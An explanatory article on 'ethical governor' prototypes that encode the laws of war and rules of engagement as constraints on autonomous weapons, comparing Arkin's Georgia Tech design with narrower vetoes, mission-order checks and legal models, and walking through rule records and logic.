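# How Ethical Governor Prototypes Turn the Laws of War into Constraints on Lethal Robots

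## What an ethical governor is and which laws it is meant to enforce

An ethical governor is software that tests each shot a robot decides to take against a stored set of rules and blocks the weapon from firing any shot that fails. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), built the best-known prototype with his students Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan between 2006 and 2009. The US Army paid for the research, and the team ran the software only in simulation.

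Some of the stored rules come from the laws of war, which bind every army. Others come from the rules of engagement, a military authority's orders to its own forces about when, where and against whom they may use force.

### The laws of war and the rules of engagement

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, govern how armies may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. States wrote much of this law into treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and the rest binds them as custom. Four of its ideas matter most for an armed robot.

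Military necessity means that force must serve a legitimate military purpose. An army may blow up a bridge to stop an advancing column, but not to punish the town after the enemy has gone. The Georgia Tech prototype also uses the term much more narrowly, for a target's priority on a scale from 1 to 5.

Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, means attacking only lawful targets, which requires telling them apart from protected people and objects. A patrol that sees two men carrying long metal objects across a field has to work out whether the objects are rifles or hoes. Under the first Additional Protocol, an attacker who remains in doubt must treat the person as a civilian.

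Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Dropping a large bomb on two riflemen beside a crowded market would fail this test. The rule has no numerical limit or formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which makes it the hardest of the four to program. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012), an overview of the project, defines proportionality as using "an appropriate level of force on a specific target given military necessity". That wording stresses the choice of weapon, but the legal test can also rule out the attack altogether, and so can the project's algorithm.

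The last idea protects people who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*: the wounded, the sick and those who surrender. The law allows enemies to shoot a rifleman until he drops his weapon and raises his hands, after which they may capture him but not shoot him. A robot therefore has to keep checking whether a target it has identified may still be attacked.

Unlike the law of war, rules of engagement are orders that commanders change from mission to mission. They may be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what the law forbids. The law might allow an attack on an enemy truck anywhere in a war zone, while the rules for one mission confine attacks to a single valley or require a senior officer's approval. A soldier who attacks the truck outside the valley disobeys an order but does not necessarily break the law of war.

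Because of this difference, Arkin's team took the governor's prohibitions from both the law of war and the rules of engagement, but took its obligations, the rules that call for firing, only from the rules of engagement. The law of war limits attacks, while the decision to attack a particular target comes from a commander.

### The Georgia Tech project and its motive

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) is the final report on a three-year project funded by the US Army Research Office. The project aimed to learn what soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the public thought of robots that kill, and to build a code of conduct into a robot's controller. Arkin called this built-in code an artificial "conscience". The project was small, with the grant covering half the time of three graduate students, part of an undergraduate's and a tenth of Arkin's own.

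The design appeared in three main versions. A 2007 technical report set out the theory and design recommendations, a second in 2009 described the working prototype, and the overview paper followed in 2012. The versions differ in ways that matter to a designer, so a claim about "the governor" should give the date of the version it refers to.

In the project's opinion survey, which closed in October 2007, 56% of respondents rejected the taking of human life by an autonomous robot in both open warfare and covert operations, and 69% thought that robots would make wars easier to start. Two thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a higher education and a liking for technology. The sample does not represent the public, but people like these would not be expected to be especially hostile to military robots.

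Arkin went ahead because he hypothesized that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, as he argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He did not expect the robots to be perfect, but he reasoned that fewer civilians would die if they broke the law less often than soldiers.

He gave six grounds for the hypothesis:

- A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while a target's identity is uncertain.
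- Engineers can give it a wider range of sensors than human senses provide, such as radar that sees through walls.
- It need not feel the anger, fear or frustration that cloud soldiers' judgment.
- It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit of people under stress of fitting new information to what they already expect. Arkin cited the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
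- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- Working beside soldiers, it could record and report their violations, and its presence alone might deter some of them.

The first ground is the strongest because it needs no advance in technology. An expendable robot can wait or move closer when a frightened soldier would shoot. The second and fifth grounds depend on software that can turn more data into correct identifications. Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that accurate discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but assumed that it would become possible. A governor cannot make up for inaccurate discrimination. If the perception system labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will correctly apply its rules as if he were one.

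The argument from emotion is also weaker than it looks, because a machine without malice can still kill civilians through error, accident or collateral damage. Arkin included these causes in his list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, though he called the thinking behind others on the list, such as revenge, ethnic hatred, profit and the lust for power, alien to artificial intelligence.

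### The soldier survey of 2006

Arkin took evidence about human conduct from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health and battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines in Iraq. The figures are now twenty years old and cover only US troops in one war, but they matter historically because they supplied much of the case for building the governor.

| Finding, as Arkin quotes it | Soldiers | Marines |
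|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

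Most of these findings concern attitudes, but about 10% of the troops reported that they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or had hit or kicked a noncombatant. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. However, none of the figures he quotes covers unlawful shootings, the only violations that a check on a weapon could stop. The survey gives good reason to think that soldiers fall short of the law, but it cannot show that a robot would do better, because Arkin had no comparable figure for robots.

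In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he wrote that ethical autonomy was in the early stages of basic research and that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". Weapons that choose their own targets have been deployed sooner. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

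### Where autonomous weapons stand at the end of 2026

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, and no treaty deals with them specifically. American policy rests on *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. Every weapon system must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it meets a specific exemption, according to a notice from DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential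 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. That period ended in September, so a designer should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon is also setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent reported on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). At the United Nations, governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of governmental experts was still working on draft text in 2025. The UN's New Agenda for Peace had aimed for a binding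 treaty by 2026, but by July of that year states had not agreed on one, partly because they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

### How the governor works

The kind of robot Arkin had in mind has a perception system, a behavioural controller and a weapon, with the governor between the controller and the weapon. The perception system turns sensor readings into labels, such as "enemy truck", with a measure of confidence. The controller proposes an action in response to those labels. Without a governor, the proposal would go straight to the weapon. Arkin and his co-authors describe the governor as a "bolt-on" component, because an engineer can add it without rebuilding the controller.

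Suppose a drone detects an enemy convoy and the controller proposes to launch a missile. The governor converts the proposal, the sensor data and the mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is properly identified", "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area designated for attacks before the mission) and "the target is near a hospital". It then checks these statements against its rules. If a rule blocks the shot, the weapon receives no command to fire. The governor notifies the robot's planning system, so that it can look for another course of action, and reports to the human operator which rule blocked the shot.

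The 2012 paper uses ρ for the proposed response and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> for the set of all unethical lethal responses. The governor must keep any ρ in that set from reaching the weapon by replacing it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ø, which means doing nothing. A response counts as "unethical" here if the stored rules exclude it, given the sensor data.

Arkin borrowed the name from the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outward as it speeds up and close a valve, cutting the steam and slowing the engine. Arkin compared the behavioural controller to the engine and the laws of war to the safe range of speeds. The two devices are more alike in purpose than in how they work. Watt's governor corrects a change in speed, which is easy to measure, after it has happened, whereas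 the ethical governor has to judge an action beforehand, and whether a shot is lawful often depends on facts that no sensor can measure directly.

In the 2012 version the governor runs its checks only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. The order is then as follows:

1. The perception system must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, the robot holds fire and may manoeuvre for a better look.
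2. Every prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the shot. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. At least one obligation must be true. If none is, the robot continues its mission without firing.
4. The software searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

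The governor repeats the evaluation with fresh evidence each time the controller proposes an action.

These checks use three terms from deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. An action is forbidden if a rule excludes it, permissible if no rule excludes it, and obligatory if a rule demands it. In ordinary moral reasoning, a person may do anything permissible, but the governor allows a lethal action only if it is also obligatory. For example, an enemy patrol far from any civilians may be a lawful target, but the robot will not fire unless a mission rule calls for attacks on such patrols.

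The paper's terms can mislead. A comment in its algorithm reads "permission given" once the prohibition checks pass, but the text later permits lethal behaviour only if an obligation also holds. An obligation is an instruction from a commander. "Obligatory" does not mean that the robot must fire, because any prohibition overrides the obligation, and the proportionality check that follows can too.

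## Choosing where the check sits and how much law it covers

The 2012 governor sits at the last point before the weapon and covers much of the law on attacks, from the protection of hospitals to proportionality. A designer could instead put the check earlier, in the mission orders or in the separate behaviours that make up the robot's controller, or later, inside a missile already in flight. The check could also enforce a few clear rules and leave the rest of the law to people. Its position limits what it can still prevent, and the more law it covers, the more the robot has to perceive correctly.

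| Design | What it blocks | What it has to perceive | What people still decide | What its designers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gate on each shot (the governor) | Any shot that breaks a prohibition, lacks an obligation, rests on too uncertain an identification or threatens too much civilian harm | The target's identity and status, protected sites nearby, civilians at risk | The mission, the stored rules and the thresholds | A working prototype in simulation |
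| Limits inside each behaviour | Unlawful responses, before the controller can propose them | Whatever facts the limits refer to | The limits, when they design each behaviour | A design on paper |
| Narrow veto inside the weapon | Attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who surrender | Those symbols, sites and signs of surrender | The target and every other legal question | A concept |
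| Constraints in the mission orders | Faulty orders, and tasks outside the permitted place, time or authority | Mostly position, time and messages from commanders | Most judgments about people and targets | Tests and simulations |
| Model of the whole legal decision | Any attack that fails one of the modelled legal tests | Every fact that the tests call for | The inputs that no sensor can supply | A design on paper |

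### A final gate on every shot

The governor can use the robot's own data and rules, as well as outside intelligence received over military networks. It is a bolt-on component with little other connection to the rest of the robot, so engineers can fit it even to a robot that reacts directly to its sensors and has no planning system. The governor would block that robot's shots in the same way, but the robot could not then look for another course of action.

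This separation makes the governor easy to inspect. A tester can enter true-or-false statements and a proposed attack, and see whether the right rule blocks it, without flying anything. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) lists the ability to name the rule that blocked an action as one advantage of constraints. Another is the mathematical certainty that a program that satisfies a constraint can never reach the state the constraint excludes.

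That certainty covers only the robot's description of the world, which can be wrong or out of date. If a medical team moved into an empty warehouse yesterday and the robot's map still shows a warehouse, the governor will allow the shot.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found this weakness throughout the small field they surveyed. The systems either used very simple methods to turn sensor data into statements or received the statements ready-made, and in the Georgia Tech scenarios the governor had the right information from the start. Another system, Ethan, chooses among emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, a technique that explores every state a model of the program can reach, to prove that Ethan picks a plan that breaks an ethical principle only if every alternative is worse. The proof is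 useful, but it depends on the planner having labelled each plan with the principles it breaks. A governor's designer could hope for a similar proof, but it would have a similar gap.

Covering more of the law also makes a governor harder to build. Nallur concluded that no known governor could do the reasoning needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The Georgia Tech prototype replaces that judgment with a numerical search over weapons and release positions.

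### Limits inside each behaviour

Arkin's 2007 report also proposed "ethical behavioral control", which builds the limits into the controller. His controller consists of many behaviours, small programs that each turn one kind of perception into one kind of response, such as following a road or attacking a vehicle. The program for attacking vehicles would contain the rule against bombing near a hospital, so it would never propose such a strike.

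Arkin wanted both mechanisms. Limits in the behaviours would keep most unlawful proposals from arising, and the governor would give a second opinion on whatever the controller still proposed. The two also test different things. Let r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub> be the responses of the separate behaviours and C the rule by which the controller combines them, so that the robot's overall response is

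ρ = C(r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>).

Ethical behavioral control constrains each behaviour's response r, whereas the governor tests the combined response ρ, which can be unacceptable even when every r is acceptable. Suppose two enemy trucks stand on either side of a hospital, both at a safe distance from it. One behaviour aims a bomb at the left truck and another aims at the right truck. A controller that averages the two aim points will drop the bomb on the hospital.

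Arkin acknowledged that he had not analysed such blends, or sequences in which one safe behaviour follows another. A governor can catch a bad blend because it tests the combined response. It may miss a bad sequence because it evaluates each proposal separately, and the 2012 algorithm keeps no running total of earlier damage. Five strikes that each endanger one bystander could all pass, although a commander who planned them as a single attack would have to weigh the danger to all five people.

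The team never reported building this part of the design. In his final report to the Army in 2009, Arkin listed three implemented components: the governor, an advisor that tells operators what they are taking responsibility for, and a model of guilt that changes the robot's behaviour. In the governor's simulations, the controller had no built-in limits and proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin still listed, among the "daunting problems remaining", how to guarantee that behaviours stay within strict ethical limits.

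### A narrow veto inside the weapon

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposed a much smaller check, called minimally-just AI. A person chooses the target as usual. The weapon aborts the attack if it unexpectedly finds a protected symbol such as the red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender in the target area, and it logs the decision for later review. The rules are few and hard-coded. Galliott and Scholz contrasted this with a "maximally-just" machine, and considered Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of one.

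This check travels with the weapon, so it can use what a missile's own seeker detects close to the target, whereas the governor's role ends at launch. If a truck's crew climbs out with raised hands while the missile is in the air, a seeker that recognises surrender could still turn the missile away.

Galliott and Scholz argued that their veto could use existing technology, and that a machine with more complex moral reasoning has more opportunities to make fatal errors, particularly when it has to resolve conflicts between interests. This is a sound warning about autonomous targeting, but it applies poorly to the governor. They described maximally-just systems as ensuring that obligatory lethal action takes place, whereas the governor never compels a shot. The extra danger comes from the controller that picks the targets. If an engineer fitted a governor to a weapon under human command, the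 governor, like their veto, would mostly block attacks.

The two designs differ more deeply in their defaults. The governor withholds fire unless it finds grounds to shoot, while the narrow veto lets the attack proceed unless it finds grounds to stop it. If the veto's seeker misses the red cross on a hospital, the bomb hits the hospital. But a person had already approved that attack, so the hospital is no worse off than with today's weapons, unless people check targets less carefully because they trust the veto. Galliott and Scholz feared that operators of more complex systems would lose their skill in moral decisions through disuse, and the same could happen, to a lesser degree, with their veto.

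Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 approved attacks would hit marked medical sites by mistake, and that the seeker recognises 90% of the marks but wrongly detects a mark in 1% of the other attacks. The veto would stop nine of the ten mistakes and abort about ten other attacks without cause, so roughly half of its aborts would be false alarms. Many commanders might accept that rate when a false alarm only delays an attack, but few might accept it when soldiers are waiting for help.

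The veto does not protect a farmer in a field, who wears no symbol and has no reason to surrender. It also has no effect when planners know about a hospital and approve the attack anyway, since the weapon responds only to protected objects that the planners did not expect. Galliott and Scholz motivated the idea partly with a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed it, but the veto would not cover that case because a train carries no protective symbol. To stop that bomb, the weapon would have to recognise civilian vehicles, and each such addition brings the veto closer to the general problem of discrimination.

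An enemy might also exploit the veto by painting a red cross on an ammunition store, which the first Additional Protocol prohibits as perfidy. Galliott and Scholz suggested comparing suspicious sites with the Red Cross's own information. Paint could also keep a system from recognising a genuine red cross. They cited an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and an image classifier read every one as a 45-mph speed limit sign. A second team repeated the test with a detector, a program that has to find the sign in a scene before labelling it, and the detector recognised every sign. That result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that detectors would withstand tricks designed to defeat them, and Galliott and Scholz called for further research. They also wanted states to share the code and images openly so that engineers could test and harden them.

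Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and Galliott and Scholz concluded that adding the veto to an existing weapon would call for a new review. Reviewers usually assess how a weapon performs and assume that people decide when to use it, but with the veto they would also have to assess a decision made by the weapon. The 2018 article describes no prototype on which to try such a review.

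### Constraints in the mission orders

A submarine robot may be out of contact with its commander for long periods, so no one can approve each step. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, proposed attaching no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions to the robot's mission orders. They argued that people could then supervise a robot ethically without constant communication.

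Software can check such orders before the robot leaves. The project's web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes syntactic validation, which tests whether an order is correctly formed, from semantic validation, which tests whether its contents make sense. For a hypothetical example, an order that contains a warning shot but leaves the authorising officer's field blank might fail the first test. An order that sends the robot to search inside its own no-fly zone would fail the second. The group does this checking with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the things a mission can contain and how they relate.

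Limits on place, time and permission are attractive mainly because the robot has to perceive so little to enforce them. It can enforce a no-fly zone if it knows its own position, a time limit if it has a clock, and a permission requirement if it can receive and verify a message. None of these requires it to tell a fighter from a civilian. Position errors can still be a problem under water, where satellite navigation does not work, but engineers can measure and bound them far more easily than errors about a person's status.

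The harder judgments remain with people. One of the project's examples, from the Naval Postgraduate School flyer *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, is a drone that escorts a lifeboat or a group of refugees. Orders can confine the drone to an area around the boat and forbid it to fire without permission, but they cannot settle whether an approaching vessel has come to attack or to help. A person has to judge that from the drone's camera images, and if the link fails, the drone can only follow whatever its orders prescribe for that case.

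The group's code repository, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, describes four standard missions of increasing sophistication. According to the flyer, the team had demonstrated its concepts in tests and simulations and was working towards field experiments. The approach therefore has a broader base of evidence than the narrow veto, but most of that evidence concerns whether robots follow well-formed orders. The commander remains responsible for whether those orders are lawful.

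In *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers tried to represent the whole legal decision. They set out the legal tests for targeting, the variables those tests need, and the structure of a hypothetical device that would apply them. A designer who follows this approach must find an input for every legal concept. A proportionality test, for instance, needs a value for the expected military advantage. If neither a sensor nor a commander can supply one, the designer finds out before anyone has written code. This makes the model more useful to designers today as a checklist than as a plan for a weapon.

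### The bottleneck objection

Nyagudi Musandu, an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected to the idea of any final gate. Musandu (2014) argued that the governor restrains lethal actions the controller has already generated but cannot generate lawful, effective ones. It does not learn, so people have to adjust it. It also slows the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and speed in that cycle can decide a fight. He added that with too few constraints, the governor might block a wide range of legitimate attacks.

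Arkin's team deliberately made the governor a bottleneck, to force a second look before any use of lethal force. But Musandu was right that the 2009 version offers no better actions, since it can only replace an unethical response with doing nothing. The 2012 overview by Arkin and colleagues added the option of substituting an acceptable response.

This answers only part of the objection, because the 2012 algorithm still withholds fire and requests a new plan when an attack would violate a prohibition. The only alternatives the governor generates are other ways of attacking the same target. Options such as waiting until a convoy has left town, or asking a patrol to stop it at a checkpoint, have to come from the planning system or the operator.

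Dennis and Fisher observed that most of the systems they surveyed could only veto or rank actions that another component suggested, and argued that ethical software should also be able to suggest actions itself. Some robots come closer to doing so. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab built one that simulates the consequences of its possible actions and can leave its task to intercept a person heading for danger. Arkin later adapted the governor to healthcare, where it monitors conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease and intervenes with words or gestures, for example when voices rise.

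In a weapon, the same ability could let the gate create new attacks as well as remove dangerous actions, and those attacks would need their own check. A designer could avoid most of this problem by limiting the substitutes to non-lethal actions, such as tracking the target, moving for a better view or asking the operator.

The lack of learning is a smaller defect than Musandu suggested, because rules that stay fixed in the field are the ones testers examined. Arkin's project put adjustment in a separate component, the ethical adaptor, which tightens the constraints after the robot has done wrong. Musandu also limited learning, accepting unsupervised learning, in which a machine finds patterns without labelled examples, only for constraining or inspecting proposed attacks. Yet one of the fourteen rules in his design lets a weapon learn by observation that a target is hostile and then attack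 it, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

Musandu's worry about a choke applies to only one kind of rule. A missing obligation makes the governor hold back from attacks the commander would have wanted, whereas a missing prohibition lets through attacks the law forbids. A designer who adds rules to make the robot more useful should therefore add obligations, and needs to be much more confident that the list of prohibitions is complete than that the list of obligations is. Musandu gave no measurement of the delay, which would matter most when a robot defends people under fire and least when a drone watches a parked convoy.

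His alternative was a "codified key", a time-stamped record of a target's characteristics that unlocks the weapon only if the record matches a rule permitting attack. If one key triggers several rules, the system waits for another key. He specified the scheme but wrote no code for it. It is also a gate between target and weapon, although one of its rules allows a missile to abort in flight.

### Using several checks together

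These designs can be combined. If a check in the orders allows a set of shots A and the governor allows a set B, the robot can fire only the shots in both sets, A ∩ B. Adding a check can never permit a shot that the others forbid, unless one of the checks can substitute a new action. Any substitute must go back through all the other checks.

The minimum check a weapon needs depends on who selects its targets. The narrow veto is a reasonable start for a weapon aimed by people, because a person has already supplied the reason to attack. If a robot selects its own targets, the veto is inadequate because it doesn't test whether there is any reason to fire. Such a robot needs a check as broad as the governor, along with limits on place and time that hold even when its perception fails.

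Extra checks also block more lawful shots. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of lawful shots and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. Two checks that each miss 10% of protected sites would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. But if both rely on the same camera and recognition software, they will tend to miss the same sites, and together could still miss close to 10%. A second check therefore improves safety more if it uses different evidence, such as a stored map or a person on the ground, than if it is another program analyzing the same image.

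## Writing a law-of-war rule as a constraint

Every check described so far, whether in the mission orders or just before the weapon fires, depends on someone translating legal rules into conditions a program can test. The Georgia Tech team did this with a standard record for each rule. The record is simple, and most of the difficulty comes from what the engineer leaves out when filling it in.

### The record and its fields

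A record has seven fields. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues printed an example unchanged from the 2009 prototype. It is a prohibition meant to protect cultural landmarks.

| Field | What it holds | Entry in the landmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the governor applies the rule on this mission | Active |
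| Short description | A label for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal text behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Classification | The rule's class, which sets its place in the queue | None printed |
| Logical form | The condition that the program evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

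The type determines whether a true condition blocks the shot or calls for it. The active flag lets staff store many rules and switch on only those a mission needs. The 2009 design also used this flag for operator overrides, so overriding a rule for one shot disabled it for the rest of the mission.

The program ignores the origin and the two descriptions when it decides whether the robot may fire. The governor uses them to word its reports to the operator, and the project's responsibility advisor uses them too. A mistake in these fields never changes a firing decision, so a test that records only whether the robot fired will not find it.

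The team defined the classification field as a legal principle, such as discrimination or proportionality, in the 2009 design, but as the rule's origin in the table for the working prototype. The first definition is more useful because the rule's origin already has its own field. Under either definition, the field only sets the order in which the program checks the rules. The order cannot change the verdict, but it can change which explanation the operator sees if the program stops at the first prohibition that holds.

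### Two stores for two kinds of rule

The governor stores its rules in two databases, long-term memory and short-term memory. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which rarely changes, and standing rules of engagement, which are general orders that apply across missions. Short-term memory holds the rules for the current mission. Obligations appear only in short-term memory, so a robot with no mission rules loaded could not fire.

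When the controller proposes an attack, a component called the constraint marshaller fetches the active records from both stores. The constraint interpreter then evaluates each logical form by looking up its names among the governor's true-or-false statements about the scene.

Staff can rewrite short-term memory for every mission, whereas a change to the stored law needs the approval of two people. The interpreter processes a rule the same way whatever its origin, but the origin determines where the rule should be stored. If an engineer files a commander's order as law, the order becomes hard to change and stays in force on missions it was never meant for. Filing a treaty rule as a mission rule is worse, because the rule disappears when staff load the next set of orders.

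### The choice of logic

In the 2007 report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Arkin planned to write the constraints in deontic logic. This logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(p) means "p is obligatory". The other two notions follow from it:

F(p) = O(NOT p), or "p is forbidden"

P(p) = NOT O(NOT p), or "p is permitted"

With these operators a program can derive one duty from another. It can also represent what someone must do after breaking a rule, such as calling for medical help after hitting a clinic. Logicians have found such duties hard to formalise, however.

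The 2009 prototype used propositional logic, which joins whole statements with AND, OR and NOT. An interpreter based on the programming language Lisp evaluated the formulas. "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" is a single unit that is either true or false, and nothing in the formula identifies the landmark or the distance. The prototype still distinguished forbidden from obligatory actions, but it did so through the type field and the fixed order of the checks, so the interpreter did not need rules for reasoning about duties.

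By 2012 Arkin and colleagues were describing the logic as first-order predicate logic, which adds variables and phrases such as "there is a building y such that". They considered deontic logic better suited to healthcare and to intimate relationships between people and robots, which call for deeper reasoning. They thought the simpler logic was enough for war, because the law of war and the rules of engagement state what they require and forbid in "relatively clearly articulated" terms. The new name probably made little difference to the program, because their printed example still had no variables and the box for applying constraints in their diagram was still labeled "Deontic Logic".

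The interpreter always finishes because the logic is simple: it only has to substitute true or false into a finite formula and evaluate the result. A tester can also try every case. The landmark rule contains two statements and so has four combinations of true and false, and a rule with ten statements has 1,024.

This also answers a mathematical objection to programming the Geneva Conventions into weapons. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes an engineer of doubtful character who delivers the software for an automatic railway switch. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. Even with the complete source code and unlimited time, the guard cannot always reach the right answer, because the task is a version of the halting problem, the question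 of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program.

The proof is sound, but the governor only evaluates short formulas over statements that other software has already labelled true or false. The result is more relevant to verification. Englert and colleagues suggested that it supports the suspicion that a robot's moral behaviour may be hard to predict or verify, and no general method can check every possible robot program. An engineer can still make a particular governor simple enough to check, which is a good reason to keep its logic small.

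Propositional logic does become too weak once an exception belongs to one particular object. Suppose that a town has two hospitals. The enemy fires mortars from the northern one and ignores a warning to stop, so it loses its legal protection. An engineer might have written the prohibition like this:

AttackOnHospital AND NOT HospitalLostProtection

Now the robot aims at the southern hospital, where nobody has done anything wrong. The first statement is true. "HospitalLostProtection" is also true, because a hospital in the town has lost its protection, so the second half of the formula is false and the prohibition no longer blocks the shot. The first-order version avoids the mistake:

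There is a building y such that Hospital(y) AND AttackOn(y) AND NOT LostProtection(y)

All three parts are true for the southern hospital, so the governor blocks the attack. An engineer could stay with propositional logic by writing a separate set of statements for each hospital on the map. Arkin's choice was adequate for the rules his team published, which have no exceptions, but the treaties behind those rules do contain exceptions.

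### Cultural property

The first half of the landmark rule, "TargetDiscriminated", repeats the identification check that the governor runs before the prohibitions. It is therefore always true at that point, and the rule reduces to "the target is near a cultural landmark". The extra condition does no harm in the Georgia Tech design, but a prohibition should not get weaker as the robot becomes less certain of its target, and this one would if another engineer copied it into a system without the earlier check. An unidentified truck beside a museum would then make the first half false, and the rule would not block the shot.

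The Hague Convention of 1954, the main treaty on cultural property in war, prohibits acts of hostility directed against such property. The published rule instead depends on how close the attack is to the property. An army that attacks a truck parked beside a museum has not directed hostilities against the museum, although it must take precautions to spare the building.

A rule based on nearness can also be too strict or too lenient. Suppose the program counts anything within 300 feet as near. In the 2009 prototype's invented weapon data, a Hellfire missile damages structures within 10 feet, and a GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb, damages them within 500 feet. The rule would block a Hellfire aimed at a truck 250 feet from a museum, even though the missile would not damage the museum. It would allow a GBU-12 aimed at a truck 400 feet away, and the bomb would damage the museum. The governor repeats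 its prohibition checks for each position from which it could release a weapon, but this doesn't change the result because the formula depends only on where the target is.

The exception for military misuse is also missing. The legal text in the record closely follows the Hague Regulations of 1907, which required attackers to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, "provided they are not being used at the time for military purposes". The 1954 convention lets a party waive the protection where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. A Second Protocol of 1999 narrowed this waiver for the states that have joined it. The building must have become a military objective through its function, and the attacker must have no feasible alternative that offers a similar advantage. The commander of a force of at least battalion size normally makes the decision and must give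 advance warning if circumstances permit.

A version closer to the treaties would read:

There is a building y such that CulturalProperty(y) AND AttackDirectedAt(y) AND NOT (MilitaryObjective(y) AND Waiver(y))

The two rules give different results in ordinary situations.

| Proposed attack | Published rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb aimed at a museum that nobody is using for war | Blocks | Blocks |
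| A missile aimed at an enemy truck beside the museum | Blocks, if the truck counts as near | Leaves the decision to the other checks |
| A missile aimed at a machine-gun post in the museum, without a waiver | Blocks | Blocks |
| The same missile after a commander has granted a waiver | Blocks | Leaves the decision to the other checks |

"Waiver(y)" has to come from a commander as a message, since no sensor can detect it. "MilitaryObjective(y)" would usually need a person's judgment as well. A designer might reasonably decide that a robot should never attack a museum and leave out the exception. But if soldiers come under fire from the museum and the robot won't attack it, an operator may switch the rule off. With the 2009 record, that would remove the protection from every museum in the area, which does more damage than an exception for one building.

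Commanders can still set a safety margin around landmarks. It belongs in a second record that lists the rules of engagement as its origin, states the distance, and is stored in short-term memory.

One of the prototype's test scenes shows how much the origin matters. The robot finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack under the landmark rule because the team's software counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark. Neither the 1907 list nor the 1954 convention's definition mentions cemeteries. A few might qualify as historic monuments, and other rules require armies to respect graves, but an ordinary cemetery is a civilian object, and fighters who gather in one do not become immune from attack.

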